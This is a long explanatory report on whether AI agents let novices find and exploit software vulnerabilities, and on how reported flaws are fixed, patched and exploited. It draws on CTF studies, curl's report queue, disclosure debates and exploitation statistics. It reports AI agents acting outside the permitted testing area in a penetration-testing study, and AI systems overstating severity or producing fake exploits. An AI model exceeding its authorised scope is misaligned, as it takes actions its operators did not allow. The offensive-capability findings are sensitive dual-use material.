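Tests by the security firm Forescout suggest that finding new flaws is becoming feasible for non-experts too. Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research* reports that 55% of models failed basic vulnerability research in 2025 and 93% failed to develop an exploit. In 2026, all the models Forescout tested could do the research, and half could produce a working exploit on their own. The best two, Claude Opus 4.6 and the open-weight Kimi K2.5, did not need complicated prompts. Like RAND's retest, these tests measured what models can do, not what beginners can do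 with them, and stronger models have come out since.

### Why advice was not enough

RAND used newer models in its later study and also replaced a person consulting a chatbot with an agent. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating the effects of these two changes, because the people and agents it studied worked on the same problems with the same models.

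Tang and colleagues studied a 24-hour university "capture the flag" contest, in which players solve security puzzles to recover hidden pieces of text. Of the 95 contestants, 41 joined the study and could use an AI assistant that the researchers had built. The researchers separately ran agents on the contest's 17 new puzzles, with up to three attempts at each. The best agent scored 4,900 of the 7,700 available points in about four hours, for under $100, which would have placed it second among the human teams. When it ran on Claude Haiku 3.5, a weaker model, it scored only 1,100, so an agent can't make up for a poor model.

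The chat logs may help explain why people got less out of the same models. People with little experience using AI for security succeeded in 27% of their tasks, compared with 62% for more experienced users. Beginners often pasted in the whole puzzle and asked for a solution, without saying what they had already tried or what error had appeared. Some repeated the request, hoping for a better answer, which worked 13% of the time. Beginners also received 91% of the refusals the researchers identified, including one for requesting a target's social security number.

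Most participants had said beforehand that they wanted to understand the model's suggestions before running them, but the median time between a suggestion and the user's report of the result was 23 seconds, and users rejected fewer than 1% of the suggested commands. For much of the contest, the person was relaying messages between the model and the computer. An agent does this itself, without leaving out error messages.

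A chatbot user has to know what to ask, which details matter, and when to abandon an approach. Beginners lack this knowledge, and an agent supplies much of it. This is probably the main reason the early trials found so little uplift and the later tests suggest so much. An attack also has many steps, so with a modest improvement at each one, a beginner who would almost always have failed can often succeed.

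*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual Use In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found the same gap between models and their users in biology. On computer-based tasks, novices with language models were about four times as accurate as novices without them, but the models often did better alone than when novices used them.

Among contestants with little knowledge of security, 64% of those experienced with AI earned middling or high scores, while 85% of those inexperienced with AI solved one puzzle or none. But Tang and colleagues measured experience with AI by how many security puzzles people said they had already solved with it, so the more successful group had already practised. Both groups were also small. The contest is therefore weak evidence that skill with AI can replace skill in security.

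A few complete beginners did well by using the model as a teacher. One contestant with no background in the subject solved several puzzles by asking for explanations and applying them to the next task, and said the hardest part was not knowing what to ask. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) describes a computer science student new to hacking who found that an agent made it easier to get started but was unsure how far to trust it. She was the study's only subject and one of its two authors, so this is weak evidence about anyone else.

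### Do weaker teams gain more or less?

In a much larger contest in November 2025, 120 teams using AI agents under human supervision and 958 teams without AI attempted at least one of the 36 challenges. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, the organiser's own report, states that about 73% of the AI teams and 46% of the others solved at least one. Hack The Box also divided the AI teams' success rate on each challenge by the rate for teams without AI. Averaged over the challenges, this ratio was 3.2 for all teams and 1.69 for the top 5%.

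Weaker teams therefore seem to have gained the most in what they could solve. Press coverage sometimes suggests the opposite because these teams gained the least in speed. According to IT Brief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026), the lower-performing AI teams were 12.5% slower than comparable human teams, often because they got stuck in unproductive loops. The top AI teams were about four times as fast as their human counterparts.

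Hack The Box reports that the AI teams were 43% faster on average, while Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes them as marginally slower. The difference matters little for estimating danger, because a slow attack can still succeed.

Ratios can also exaggerate the help that weak teams got. On "very easy" challenges, 42.6% of AI teams and 19.1% of human teams succeeded, a gap of 23.5 points. On "easy" challenges, 20.1% of AI teams and 5.9% of human teams succeeded, a gap of 14.2 points. Although the gap was smaller on "easy" challenges, the AI teams' success rate was 3.4 times the human rate there, compared with 2.2 times on "very easy" ones, because the human rate was so much lower.

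The more serious problem is that teams chose whether to compete with agents. Connecting an agent to the contest took some technical ability, so the people on even the weakest AI teams may have been more skilled than those on the weakest human teams. Hack The Box, which sells training for people and AI agents, recommends buying more of both. Its figures are consistent with a large benefit for less skilled people, but they can't show how much of that benefit came from the agents.

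### Where experience still counts

*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest randomised evidence on people who use agents, though not all its participants were beginners. The researchers paired 40 people, mainly by experience in testing networks for weaknesses, and randomly gave one person in each pair an agent, Claude Code running the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Everyone had eight hours to attack identical copies of a practice network, in which only an outer zone was reachable from outside. The researchers also ran the agent once by itself.

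| | People with the agent | People without AI | Agent alone, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of valid findings | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Average score, weighted by severity | 66 | 27 | 76 |
| Found flaws in the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 | No |
| Acted outside the permitted area | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 | Yes |
| Total actions outside it | 505 | 8 | 73 |

In 18 of the 20 pairs, the person with the agent had more findings and a higher score. This difference is too consistent to be chance, and much clearer than any difference in RAND's chatbot trial. The agent alone found more than the average person who used it, which fits the university contest results. A beginner who let it run on its own might have done as well as many of the experienced testers.

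But the agent alone did not get past the outer zone, while most of the people working with it did. They intervened 1,131 times in total, mostly to tell it what to do next. This suggests that human judgement was still useful for going deeper, although a single autonomous run is weak evidence of a limit and a stronger model might have got through. The highest score, 158, went to someone working without AI.

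Other researchers report similar limits. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) describes an agent that needed an expert's help at critical steps to exploit a complicated flaw in a hardened version of Linux. CTech's *Wiz and Irregular find AI can crack complex targets* reports that agents attacked quickly and cheaply when a person gave them a clear target, but did much worse when they had to choose targets and set priorities themselves. Bruce Schneier writes in a July essay on Schneier on Security that all these models do better when skilled attackers use them, but need less and less direction. A beginner can gain a great deal from an agent and still be far less dangerous than an expert using the same one.

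The rule violations in Yu and colleagues' study are evidence about careless actors. The researchers told participants which systems they could attack. Those working without AI almost always kept to the rules, but three-quarters of those with an AI agent broke them at least once. Although four people accounted for 87% of the 505 violations, breaking the rules was still common among the rest.

### Has the expertise moved into the tool?

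If a beginner with an agent can do what once took an expert, the expertise comes partly from the model and partly from the supporting software, often called a harness. The harness selects the code to examine, instructs the model and checks its answers. An expert can write the instructions for the model once, and thousands of people who couldn't have written them can then use them.

Galea Curmi and Wilde found that expert instructions and a map of the code help weaker models most. They also measured the effect of each separately. They first gave four models a minimal prompt that asked for security flaws in a file. They then replaced it with detailed instructions, which listed kinds of vulnerability and explained how to avoid false alarms, and finally added an automatically generated map of how the program's parts connect. The table shows the average number of vulnerabilities each model found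 in one production program, counting only those that survived review.

| Model | Minimal prompt | Detailed instructions | Instructions and map |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80 | 86.5 | 80 |
| Composer-2.5 | 72.5 | 91.5 | 87 |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.5 | 71.5 | 42 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13 | 21 | 25.5 |

Detailed instructions more than doubled what GLM-5.1 found but made little difference to GPT-5.5, the strongest model, which needed almost none of the expertise they contained. The map worked better than the instructions only for Gemma, the smallest model, and the other three did worse with it. Each set-up was run only twice and results varied widely between runs, so the smaller differences may be noise.

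The minimal prompt is the most relevant to beginners because anyone could have written it. With it, GPT-5.5 found 80 vulnerabilities for about $100 a run, and Composer-2.5 found 72.5 for about $6. A person who can afford a good model apparently doesn't need to know what a vulnerability looks like to find one. Someone with only a small free model can make up part of the difference by using an expert's published instructions.

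Even the minimal prompt ran inside DeepSec, the study's open-source scanner, which did some of an expert's work. It first picked out suspicious files and later had the model re-examine its findings. Typing the same sentence into a chatbot would probably produce worse results. The researchers also chose the program, ran the scanner and reviewed its output. The study shows that expertise can be built into the tool, but because it included no novices, it doesn't show whether beginners would use the tool well.

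Judging the results still takes some skill. With the minimal prompt, about 10% of GPT-5.5's security reports failed the review or remained unconfirmed, as did 32% of Gemma's. The models also tended to overstate how severe their findings were. These errors matter less to an attacker, who can discard what doesn't work, than to a maintainer who receives the whole list.

### First-time finders

If AI has made beginners much more capable, some of them should appear in the public records of known vulnerabilities. Lbath and colleagues counted 10,326 different finders credited between January and October 2026, up from 3,987 in the same months of 2025. First-time finders' share of the credits jumped to 70%, after falling every year from 2022 to 2025.

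The CyberScoop reporter would be one of these newcomers, and he was a beginner, but many of the others may not be. Lbath and colleagues call a finder first-time if no earlier record since 2018 had credited that name. A professional who had spent ten years writing confidential reports for clients would qualify the first time a public record named her, as would an experienced programmer who began checking his own company's software this year. An established researcher who adopted a new pseudonym, or a firm that changed its name, could also count as new.

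Only 43% of the records published in 2026 name a finder, so the number of named finders could rise simply because more projects started giving credit. The records that credit an AI system come from only a few dozen organisations each quarter, which doesn't fit with thousands of amateurs using chatbots, though most records don't name any tool.

AI is a plausible reason why so many new names appeared in a single year, even if few of the newcomers are unskilled. A competent programmer who never had weeks to spend on a stranger's code may be willing to spend an evening and $20 on it with AI. In that case, AI would be helping someone who already understood software, which would tell us little about people who can't program. Asking a few hundred first-time finders about their training and tools would help show which group is larger.

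A survey would reach only people who reported what they found. Beginners who searched and found nothing leave no record, so the number of newcomers doesn't show how often beginners succeed. The records also leave out anyone who found a flaw and kept it to use or sell.

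## Whether the flaws found are fixed in time

A newly found flaw stays dangerous until someone confirms and patches it and the people who run the software install the patch. The WPIDE report led to a patch in nine days, but many reports wait for months and some never lead to one. So if newcomers double the number of flaws reported, software may become only slightly safer.

### From bad reports to too many good ones

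The maintainers of curl have described their queue of vulnerability reports in unusual detail. *The pressure*, by curl's founder, Stenberg (2026), says the program may have thirty billion installations, including in phones, cars and printers. A bug bounty that ran from 2019 until the end of January 2026 paid finders a total of more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. More than 15% of reports described a real vulnerability in earlier years, but less than 5% did in 2025.

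Chatbots had obviously made up many of the bad reports, and Stenberg suspects that AI had misled the senders of others. Disproving the reports sometimes took a long time, so the project removed the incentive to send them by no longer paying for reports. The project may have been an extreme case, since reports to comparable projects such as Ruby, Node and Rails did not rise meaningfully over the same period.

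The reports improved suddenly in March 2026. The following month, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that 15% to 16% were again real vulnerabilities, and that many more of the rest described genuine bugs with no effect on security. Almost every sender now used AI. People from more than 25 other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told him they saw the same trend, although maintainers with no complaints may not have answered his informal poll.

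The end of the payments could explain some of the improvement at curl. But Aas says the same change happened across open-source software in early 2026, which suggests that better models mattered more. He adds that AI-written reports still often get a flaw's severity wrong.

Good reports turned out to be a heavier burden on the maintainers than bad ones. By May, reports were arriving at twice the 2025 rate, or more than one a day, and the share that described real vulnerabilities had about tripled, so there were roughly six times as many vulnerabilities to fix. For each one, the maintainers write a patch, work out when the flaw entered the code, and publish an explanation for users. Stenberg was spending almost all his time on this work, and his wife voiced concern about his working hours for the first time.

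curl's maintainers accepted no vulnerability reports in July so that they could recover. They went back to reviewing new features and improving the documentation, which reminded them why they enjoyed the work. On 15 September they received a report of a flaw that could, under rare conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. It was only the third high-severity flaw in curl since 2021 (Stenberg, 2026, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*). They confirmed it within hours and released the patch on 14 October. The break carried some risk, because if someone had found this flaw in early July, the report would probably have waited until August.

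Flaws that serious are rare. Most of the new reports are about minor flaws, some of which depend on combinations of settings that no real program is likely to use. The maintainers can't ignore these reports, because if they refuse to issue a CVE record for a real vulnerability, somebody else can issue one.

In November an automated service run by Anthropic sent the project 45 supposed vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, describes what the maintainers made of them:

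| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Bug with no effect on security | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Following the advice in the last report would have created the flaw it warned about. Each of the other 44 did little harm, and 41 of them helped the maintainers find something to improve, but checking all 45 took days of hard work. Stenberg wondered whether to stay in the scheme if the findings remained so trivial. But the same service had found the serious flaw in September, and a maintainer who ignored its reports to save time would have missed it.

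### What it costs to prove and fix a flaw

Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, explain why cheap discovery doesn't make repairs cheap. "Bugonomics" is their name for the economics of finding, proving and fixing flaws. They divide the cost of a search into generating suspected flaws (G), checking them (V), preparing patches and tests (R), and the maintainers' work of setting priorities, reviewing and releasing (T). The cost of each fix that a maintainer accepts is then

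(G + V + R + T) / (number of suspected flaws × share that are real).

Proving a flaw's impact also takes work when a maintainer needs to know how dangerous the flaw is before deciding what to fix first.

Suppose a maintainer needs 2 hours to check each report and another 10 hours to fix each real flaw and release the fix. These figures are invented, but the proportions are close to curl's.

| Reports received | Real flaws | Hours checking | Hours repairing | Total hours | Hours per fix |
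|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, of which 5% are real | 5 | 200 | 50 | 250 | 50 |
| 100, of which 15% are real | 15 | 200 | 150 | 350 | 23 |
| 200, of which 15% are real | 30 | 400 | 300 | 700 | 23 |

Better reports halve the work per fix but increase the total work. In the first case, the maintainer spends four-fifths of the time checking reports, mostly ones that end up rejected. In the third case, the total work almost triples, and a team with only 350 hours to spare would leave half of the real flaws unfixed.

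Making discovery cheaper barely helps. In the third case, the senders spend a total of $4,000 at $20 a report. The remaining work costs $70,000 if a maintainer's time is worth $100 an hour. Free discovery would reduce the combined cost by about 5%, and the maintainers would save nothing.

Maintainers would gain much more if senders checked their own findings first. If they received reports of only the 30 real flaws, the work would fall from 700 hours to 360, and the team with 350 hours could repair all but one. Pesoli and colleagues treat checking as part of producing a finding, and they expect reports with solid evidence and a tested patch to become more valuable as unsupported suspicions become easy to produce. Lbath and colleagues found two reward programmes that now require proof with every report, but nobody has measured whether the rule helps.

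A non-expert could probably meet such a requirement in many cases. Stenberg observes that demonstrating a flaw used to be a complicated part of a reporter's work and now takes "a prompt or two". Patches are harder to produce. Some patches that Anthropic's service suggested for curl were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to study the report and write the fix.

An attacker also has to turn a suspected flaw into a working exploit, which can cost far more than finding the flaw. Pesoli and colleagues cite a broker that offered $5 million to $7 million for iPhone zero-days in 2024, but that price was for exclusive, reliable access rather than for a bug. Still, an attacker doesn't have to write a patch, avoid breaking other people's software, or persuade anyone to install it.

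### How long repairs take

More flaws have come to light in 2026, but there is no clear sign that vendors take longer to fix them. Lbath and colleagues examined 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes researchers' findings to software vendors and gives them 120 days to act. The median time from report to released fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. In the latest quarter it was 148 days, the highest in the series, but this figure is based on only six weeks of data and 28 fixed cases.

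The median covers only flaws that vendors fixed, so a report that a vendor ignores doesn't raise it. None of the sampled advisories credits an AI system, so the figures are better evidence that vendors have kept up with ordinary reports than that they can handle AI-generated ones. In 2026, Google's Chrome team fixed flaws reported by outsiders in a median of 36 to 45 days, down from 50 days in 2020 to 2023. The median was 16 to 26 days for the 2026 reports that credited an AI system, which is some evidence that vendors can handle AI-generated reports.

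Even if repair times stay the same, an increase in reports can leave users with more unrepaired flaws. If a vendor receives 100 valid reports a month and takes three and a half months to fix each flaw, about 350 reported flaws are unrepaired at any time. If it receives 200 a month and takes just as long, about 700 are. The vendor is repairing twice as many flaws, which is good for users in the long run, but an attacker searching the software today has twice as many reported flaws to find.

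### Reports that nobody acts on

Whether anyone fixes a flaw at all varies much more than how long the repair takes. Lbath and colleagues distinguish programmes that send outside maintainers a large volume of reports from those that send a smaller, selected set:

| Programme | How it reports | Reports | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Project Zero, 2019–2021 | Selected | 376 | 93% |
| Google's Big Sleep | Selected | 87 | 94% |
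| FuzzingBrain | Selected | 62 | 58% |
| Patch the Planet | In bulk | 2,118 | 24% |
| Anthropic, after review by an outside firm | In bulk | 1,871 | 25% |
| Anthropic, sent directly | In bulk | 3,216 | 5% |
| XBOW | In bulk | 1,060 | 12% |

The fix rate for bulk reports was already low before language models were finding many flaws. Linux developers' 26% rate for syzbot's reports dates from 2019 to 2023.

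The comparison can't show that maintainers would fix most flaws if senders were more selective. Suppose maintainers fix 90% of serious flaws and 10% of trivial ones, regardless of how the reports arrive. A programme that sends 90 serious flaws and 10 trivial ones will see 82% fixed, while one that sends 10 serious flaws and 90 trivial ones will see 18% fixed. Lbath and colleagues warn that the programmes differ in the software they target, the validity and severity of their findings, and how long maintainers have had to respond. Microsoft and Apple also have paid staff to handle reports, while many bulk reports go to volunteers.

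Selective programmes don't necessarily get more flaws fixed, either. Patch the Planet's reports led to 506 fixes, compared with 351 for Project Zero's, but more than 1,600 of its reports had not led to a fix by November. Some of those may be minor or mistaken, but the valid ones describe flaws that remain in the software, and anyone with a similar model may be able to find them.

Anthropic's figures come from its public ledger of the flaws its models have found and it has reported. The ledger's two rows add up to 629 fixes for 5,087 reports, or about 12%. A critical review by the security firm VulnCheck, covered in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), counted 217 flaws that the ledger marked as fixed and 4,866 others that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. That puts the share fixed at about 4%. The two totals are almost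 the same, so the gap probably comes from different ways of counting a fix.

On either count, the number of flaws a company finds is a poor measure of how much safer it has made people. But the ledger doesn't show that the effort has failed, because maintainers have had little time to deal with the most recent reports. A fairer test would be to count how many of the serious flaws reported in one month were fixed 90 days later.

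The outside firm's review may also have helped, since maintainers fixed 25% of the reviewed reports and 5% of those Anthropic sent directly. But maintainers might have fixed more of the reviewed reports anyway if reviewers chose the most serious findings or if those reports went out earlier.

The security company Aisle, which also searches curl with AI, works more closely with the project. It has found 35 of curl's published vulnerabilities, more than any other group, and its employees have written several dozen changes to the code. Stenberg says he has "nothing but positive experiences" of working with them. A beginner with one finding can't help that much, but can at least confirm that the flaw is real and explain it in a short paragraph, so the maintainer doesn't have to read hundreds of lines of generated text.

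### Patches that nobody installs

Lbath and colleagues cite Verizon's finding that organisations had fully remediated only 26% of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025. Attackers are already using these flaws, so one would expect organisations to treat them as urgent. Organisations may have fixed some of the rest on most of their machines, but an attacker may need only one machine that they missed.

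Automatic updates help, but they still leave many computers unpatched for weeks. In older research covering 8.4 million vulnerable computers, half had the patch after 27 days if the software updated itself silently, and after 41 days if users had to act. Within companies, a patch for software on employees' computers can take more than six months to reach 90% of the machines.

Sometimes the person who wants the patch can't install it. Stenberg describes a meeting with a large American power company whose security scanner had found an old copy of curl's code, with several publicly known vulnerabilities, in a Windows system folder. The company asked him to update it, but he couldn't because another program had put it there, and only that program's maker knew how to replace it without breaking anything. Thousands of Windows programs include curl's code this way. Each maker has to adopt the repaired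 version and then get its own customers to update.

The delays at each step combine. The chance that a particular user has protection against a particular reported flaw is

share of reported flaws repaired × share of users who have installed the repair.

If 25% of a programme's reports lead to fixes and half of users have updated, the chance that a given user has the fix for a reported flaw is 12.5%. If 93% of reports lead to fixes, that chance is about 47% when half of users have updated and 84% when 90% have. In the model of early danger and later safety, the danger passes only if this chance exceeds 50%. The same discoveries could therefore make users less safe in the first month after a release and safer six months later.

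Organisations that run old systems with few security staff may never reach that later stage. Murphy and Stone argue that theories about whether AI favours attack or defence usually assume that defenders will respond to a growing threat. Many companies respond only after an attack has damaged them, partly because much of the damage falls on other people. If thieves steal customers' card numbers, for example, the company is rarely liable for all of the customers' losses, so it has less reason to pay for prevention.

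Old software also makes patches harder to install. Manual procedures require someone to be available for work that should take minutes, and companies with homemade systems can't rely on a large vendor to maintain everything. Murphy and Stone warn that matching today's best defenders won't be enough for such companies, because attackers will develop exploits sooner than they can now. If they are right, a company that cuts its patching delay from six months to two weeks could still be no safer.

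Once a patch is released, delays in installing it become more dangerous, because attackers can compare the patched version with the old one to find the flaw. In demonstrations, AI models have built working exploits from public patches within hours. Maintainers can't prevent this by leaving the flaw out of their announcement, because anyone can examine the change.

Well-meaning people study patches as well. Stenberg reports that as soon as curl announces a set of repairs, an "army" of researchers with AI looks for mistakes in them and for similar flaws nearby. This could catch an incomplete repair like the first one for WPIDE, but it also leads to more reports, and more patches for users to install. Aas recommends automating releases as far as possible, to get patches out faster and to keep maintainers from burning out.

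### When several people find the same flaw

In October 2026, two flaws in PHP tested the custom of keeping a vulnerability secret until there is a patch. The flaws were in PHP itself, so a website could be vulnerable even if its own code was secure. Both had a severity of 9.2 out of 10, according to The Hacker News, a security news site. Researchers at OpenAI and the security companies Wiz and Calif had reported the flaws.

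The details were due to be published on 22 October, the agreed date, but they leaked on 20 October, and PHP released emergency fixes the next day. Attackers began trying to exploit a flaw before 22 October. According to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026), the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, were among those that temporarily limited access to their sites. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reported that by 26 October attacks had succeeded against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but no mass exploitation had been reported.

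This was a good outcome given how widely people use PHP. But five days is a short time, and an attacker who quietly broke into a few valuable sites might have gone unnoticed. Secrecy was also already failing before the leak. Three parties had reported the same flaw within six weeks, so someone who intended to exploit it might have found it too.

A rough calculation shows how this changes the value of a 90-day deadline. Suppose that on average one more person independently finds a flaw every six weeks, and that one finder in ten is malicious. The chance that at least one attacker finds it within 90 days is

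1 − e^(−0.1 × 90/42), or about 19%.

The rediscovery rate within seven days is about 1.7%. RAND's 90-day figure, which counted any second finder who disclosed the flaw, was only 0.87%. PHP is popular and many people were searching it for flaws, so its flaws may be much easier to rediscover than most. But the curl maintainers now receive detailed duplicate reports too, which suggests that easy rediscovery isn't confined to PHP.

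Linux kernel maintainers want bugs found with a language model treated as already public, presumably because another person's model can find the same bug as easily. Secrecy then hides the flaw mainly from people who could help fix it, and delays the repair while attackers may already be working on the flaw.

Treating every such flaw as public would create a different problem for vendors that take months to write a patch. The median repair time in the Zero Day Initiative's records is longer than 90 days, so a strict 90-day deadline would make more than half of those flaws public before there was a fix. A one-week deadline would expose almost all of them unless vendors worked much faster. Some probably could, since a vendor given 120 days has little reason to finish in 30.

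Since 26 October, the curl project has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, where anyone can help assess and repair them, and to keep only the more serious ones private. More than 90% of its reports fall below the threshold for private reporting. Stenberg accepts that attackers will get slightly more time to use the minor flaws, but he sees no other way for the maintainers to cope. For the serious flaw in September, the maintainers kept the details secret for the 29 days until the release, and planned to give advance warning to their paying customers and the distributors who package curl for Linux.

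A shorter period of secrecy is better for people whose software updates itself, because they get the fix sooner and attackers have less time to find the flaw independently. It helps an organisation like the power company much less, because it can't install the fix right away. The sooner the details become public, the sooner attackers can use them against the old copy it is still running.

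## Whether more attacks have followed

Slow repairs do harm only if somebody attacks in the meantime. The records show a modest rise in the number of exploited flaws and no clear change in how soon attacks begin, even though the number of published flaws more than doubled in 2026 and language models in demonstrations have turned public patches into exploits within hours.

### How soon attacks begin

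CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, keeps a catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities and adds a flaw once it has reliable evidence of an attack. Lbath and colleagues examined flaws that CISA listed within 90 days of their CVE record. The median time from record to listing was between 2 and 5 days in every year from 2022 to 2026, and 24% to 30% of each year's listings came on or before the day of the record. Neither figure has a trend, though the 2026 data only include records published through mid-July.

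The security firm Mandiant, cited by Lbath and colleagues, reports that in 2018 and 2019 the first known attack on a flaw came an average of 63 days after the patch. By 2023 the average was 5 days. Mandiant's estimate for 2025 is −7 days, meaning that attacks began, on average, a week before the patch came out. Language models can't have caused most of this fall, because it happened before they were finding vulnerabilities in real software.

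CISA's and Mandiant's figures can both be right, partly because one is a median and the other a mean. Suppose attackers exploit ten flaws. They start 100 days before the patch for one flaw, 10 days before it for another, on the day of the patch for a third, and 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 10 and 15 days after it for the rest. The mean is −7 days, or a week before the patch, but the median is 2.5 days after it. Without the flaw that attackers used in secret for 100 days, the mean would be about 3 days after the patch. A negative mean is therefore a sign of long-running zero-day attacks, and doesn't show that attackers now exploit known flaws sooner after a patch.

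VulnCheck keeps a larger catalogue than CISA's. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that VulnCheck's median time from publication to listing fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. These medians are much longer than CISA's because they include flaws that attackers first used long after publication, which Lbath and colleagues left out. The number of flaws that attackers exploited within 31 days of publication stayed at roughly 200, so the drop in the median may not mean that attackers have become faster.

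| Source | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lbath and colleagues | Median time from record to CISA listing, if within 90 days | 2 to 5 days, no trend |
| VulnCheck | Median time from record to listing, all newly exploited flaws | 120 days in 2025, 80 in early 2026 |
| Mandiant | Mean time from patch to first observed attack | 5 days in 2023, −7 in 2025 |

Other firms measure attacks on live servers. CrowdSec's *Exploitation in 2026* (2026) uses signals from 500,000 servers to track 332 exploited flaws from late 2024 to mid-2026. Attackers targeted 36% of these flaws within a day of publication and another 27% within a week. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a similar figure from the security company Rapid7 for the third quarter of 2026. Both figures cover only exploited flaws, which are a small minority of all flaws.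 An organisation that takes a month to patch an exploited flaw is usually too late, but CISA's figures suggest that this was already true in 2022.

Public exploit code hasn't appeared sooner either. Lbath and colleagues found that it appeared a median of 5 days after the vulnerability's record in 2026, compared with 1 to 2 days from 2020 to 2025. More exploit code is being published, but much of it is worthless. Peterson (2026) writes in *Death By 20,000 PoCs* that fake AI-written exploits now commonly follow the announcement of a prominent flaw. VulnCheck's reviewers most often reject a supposed exploit because it contains no exploit code.

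### How many flaws attackers exploit

VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) counts 495 flaws with first evidence of exploitation in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of the number of new CVE records. If that percentage held steady, doubling the number of new records from 50,000 to 100,000 would double the number of exploited flaws from about 700 to 1,400. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, reported in November that the year's total had passed 100,000.

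VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation* counted 432 newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2025, or 1.9% of vulnerability records. In the first half of 2026, the count rose to 495, but the share fell to about 1.4%. These percentages imply that the number of records grew from about 23,000 to about 35,000. If the share had stayed at 1.9%, attackers would have exploited about 670 flaws in that period.

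Zero Day Clock, a website that combines several public catalogues, also shows the number of newly exploited flaws rising but not doubling. It counts 868 in 2024, 852 in 2025, and 674 in the first eight months of 2026.

| | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE records, January to June | about 23,000 | about 35,000 | +55% |
| Newly exploited flaws, January to June (VulnCheck) | 432 | 495 | +15% |
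| Newly exploited flaws per month (Zero Day Clock) | 71 | 84 | +19% |
| Flaws exploited by the day of their record, per month (VulnCheck) | 21 | 19 | −9% |

The last row comes closest to counting zero-days. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) found that attackers had exploited 29% of 2025's 884 newly exploited flaws on or before the day the flaw's record was published, up from 23.6% in 2024. The share fell to 23.4% in the first half of 2026. If attackers were using AI to find new flaws on a large scale, this share should have risen, but the rise may take a long time to appear. Lbath and colleagues cite an older study in which zero-day attacks lasted 312 days on average before anyone disclosed the flaw, so attacks that began in the spring of 2026 might come to light only in 2027.

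The other counts may also end too early to show whether attacks have increased. VulnCheck's stops in June 2026 and Zero Day Clock's in August, before the steepest part of the rise in vulnerability records. About 58,000 records appeared in the first eight months of the year and about 32,000 in the next two.

Zero Day Clock also warns against dividing the number of exploited flaws by the number of published ones, which is how the 1.4% figure is calculated. More organisations can now issue CVE records, so the number of records would have grown somewhat even if nobody had found more flaws. Many of the flaws that attackers first exploited in 2026 also have records from earlier years. The percentage is therefore not the chance that attackers will exploit a particular new flaw.

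Some flaws are much more likely to be exploited than others. Zero Day Clock gives an example in which attackers exploit 2.7% of critical flaws within 90 days, compared with 0.92% of those rated high. *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* (Tsarfaty and Begam, 2026) also finds that attacks concentrate on a small group of high-impact flaws. The flaws published in 2026 were more severe than earlier ones, so one would have expected attackers to exploit a larger share of them.

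Rapid7 (2026) reports a sharper increase for an earlier period, with confirmed attacks on 146 newly disclosed flaws of high or critical severity in 2025, up from 71 in 2024. The combined catalogues hardly changed that year, so attackers may have moved towards newer and more serious flaws without exploiting more flaws overall. The doubling came before the surge in records, so the surge can't explain it.

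Attackers exploited about 26 flaws a month in web publishing software and its plugins in 2026, up from 6 in 2021, while the figure for operating systems stayed near 7. WPIDE is in the first category. But some of the growth may reflect better detection. CrowdSec became a major new source for VulnCheck's catalogue in 2025, and the catalogue grows when more servers report attacks, even if attackers do nothing new.

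Attackers are about as likely to exploit flaws found with AI as other flaws. Poireault reports that they had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI, or 1.3%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.7% to 2.2%. Anthropic's programme for finding flaws had produced more than 23,000 results, of which 126 had become CVE records and one had a confirmed attack. Patrick Garrity, who wrote the VulnCheck report, concludes that frontier models are for now more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws before the software's makers do. The figures support him for published flaws, but they can't cover flaws that attackers found and kept secret.

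### The South Korean bank attacks

The best-known attack with AI agents took place in South Korea between late September and early October 2026. Claims Journal's *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (2026), a Reuters story, counts at least nine banks that had disclosed attacks or that local media had named as targets. Jhoo (2026), in *Police expand financial hacking probe team to 43, add forensic specialists*, reports data leaks at seven financial firms. Smalley (2026), in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*, puts the number of people affected at 68,000 or more. Two firms account for nearly all of them:

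| Firm | People affected |
|---|---|
| Yegaram Savings Bank | about 40,000 |
| Shinhan Bank | about 25,000 |
| KB Kookmin Bank | 119 |
| Hana Bank | 89 |

The data from Shinhan included names, phone numbers, annual incomes and loan limits, which would help a scammer pose as a lender. *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026) reports that the attacker got into one bank through a service that let loan brokers check on applications, and into another through a system for employees' mobile work.

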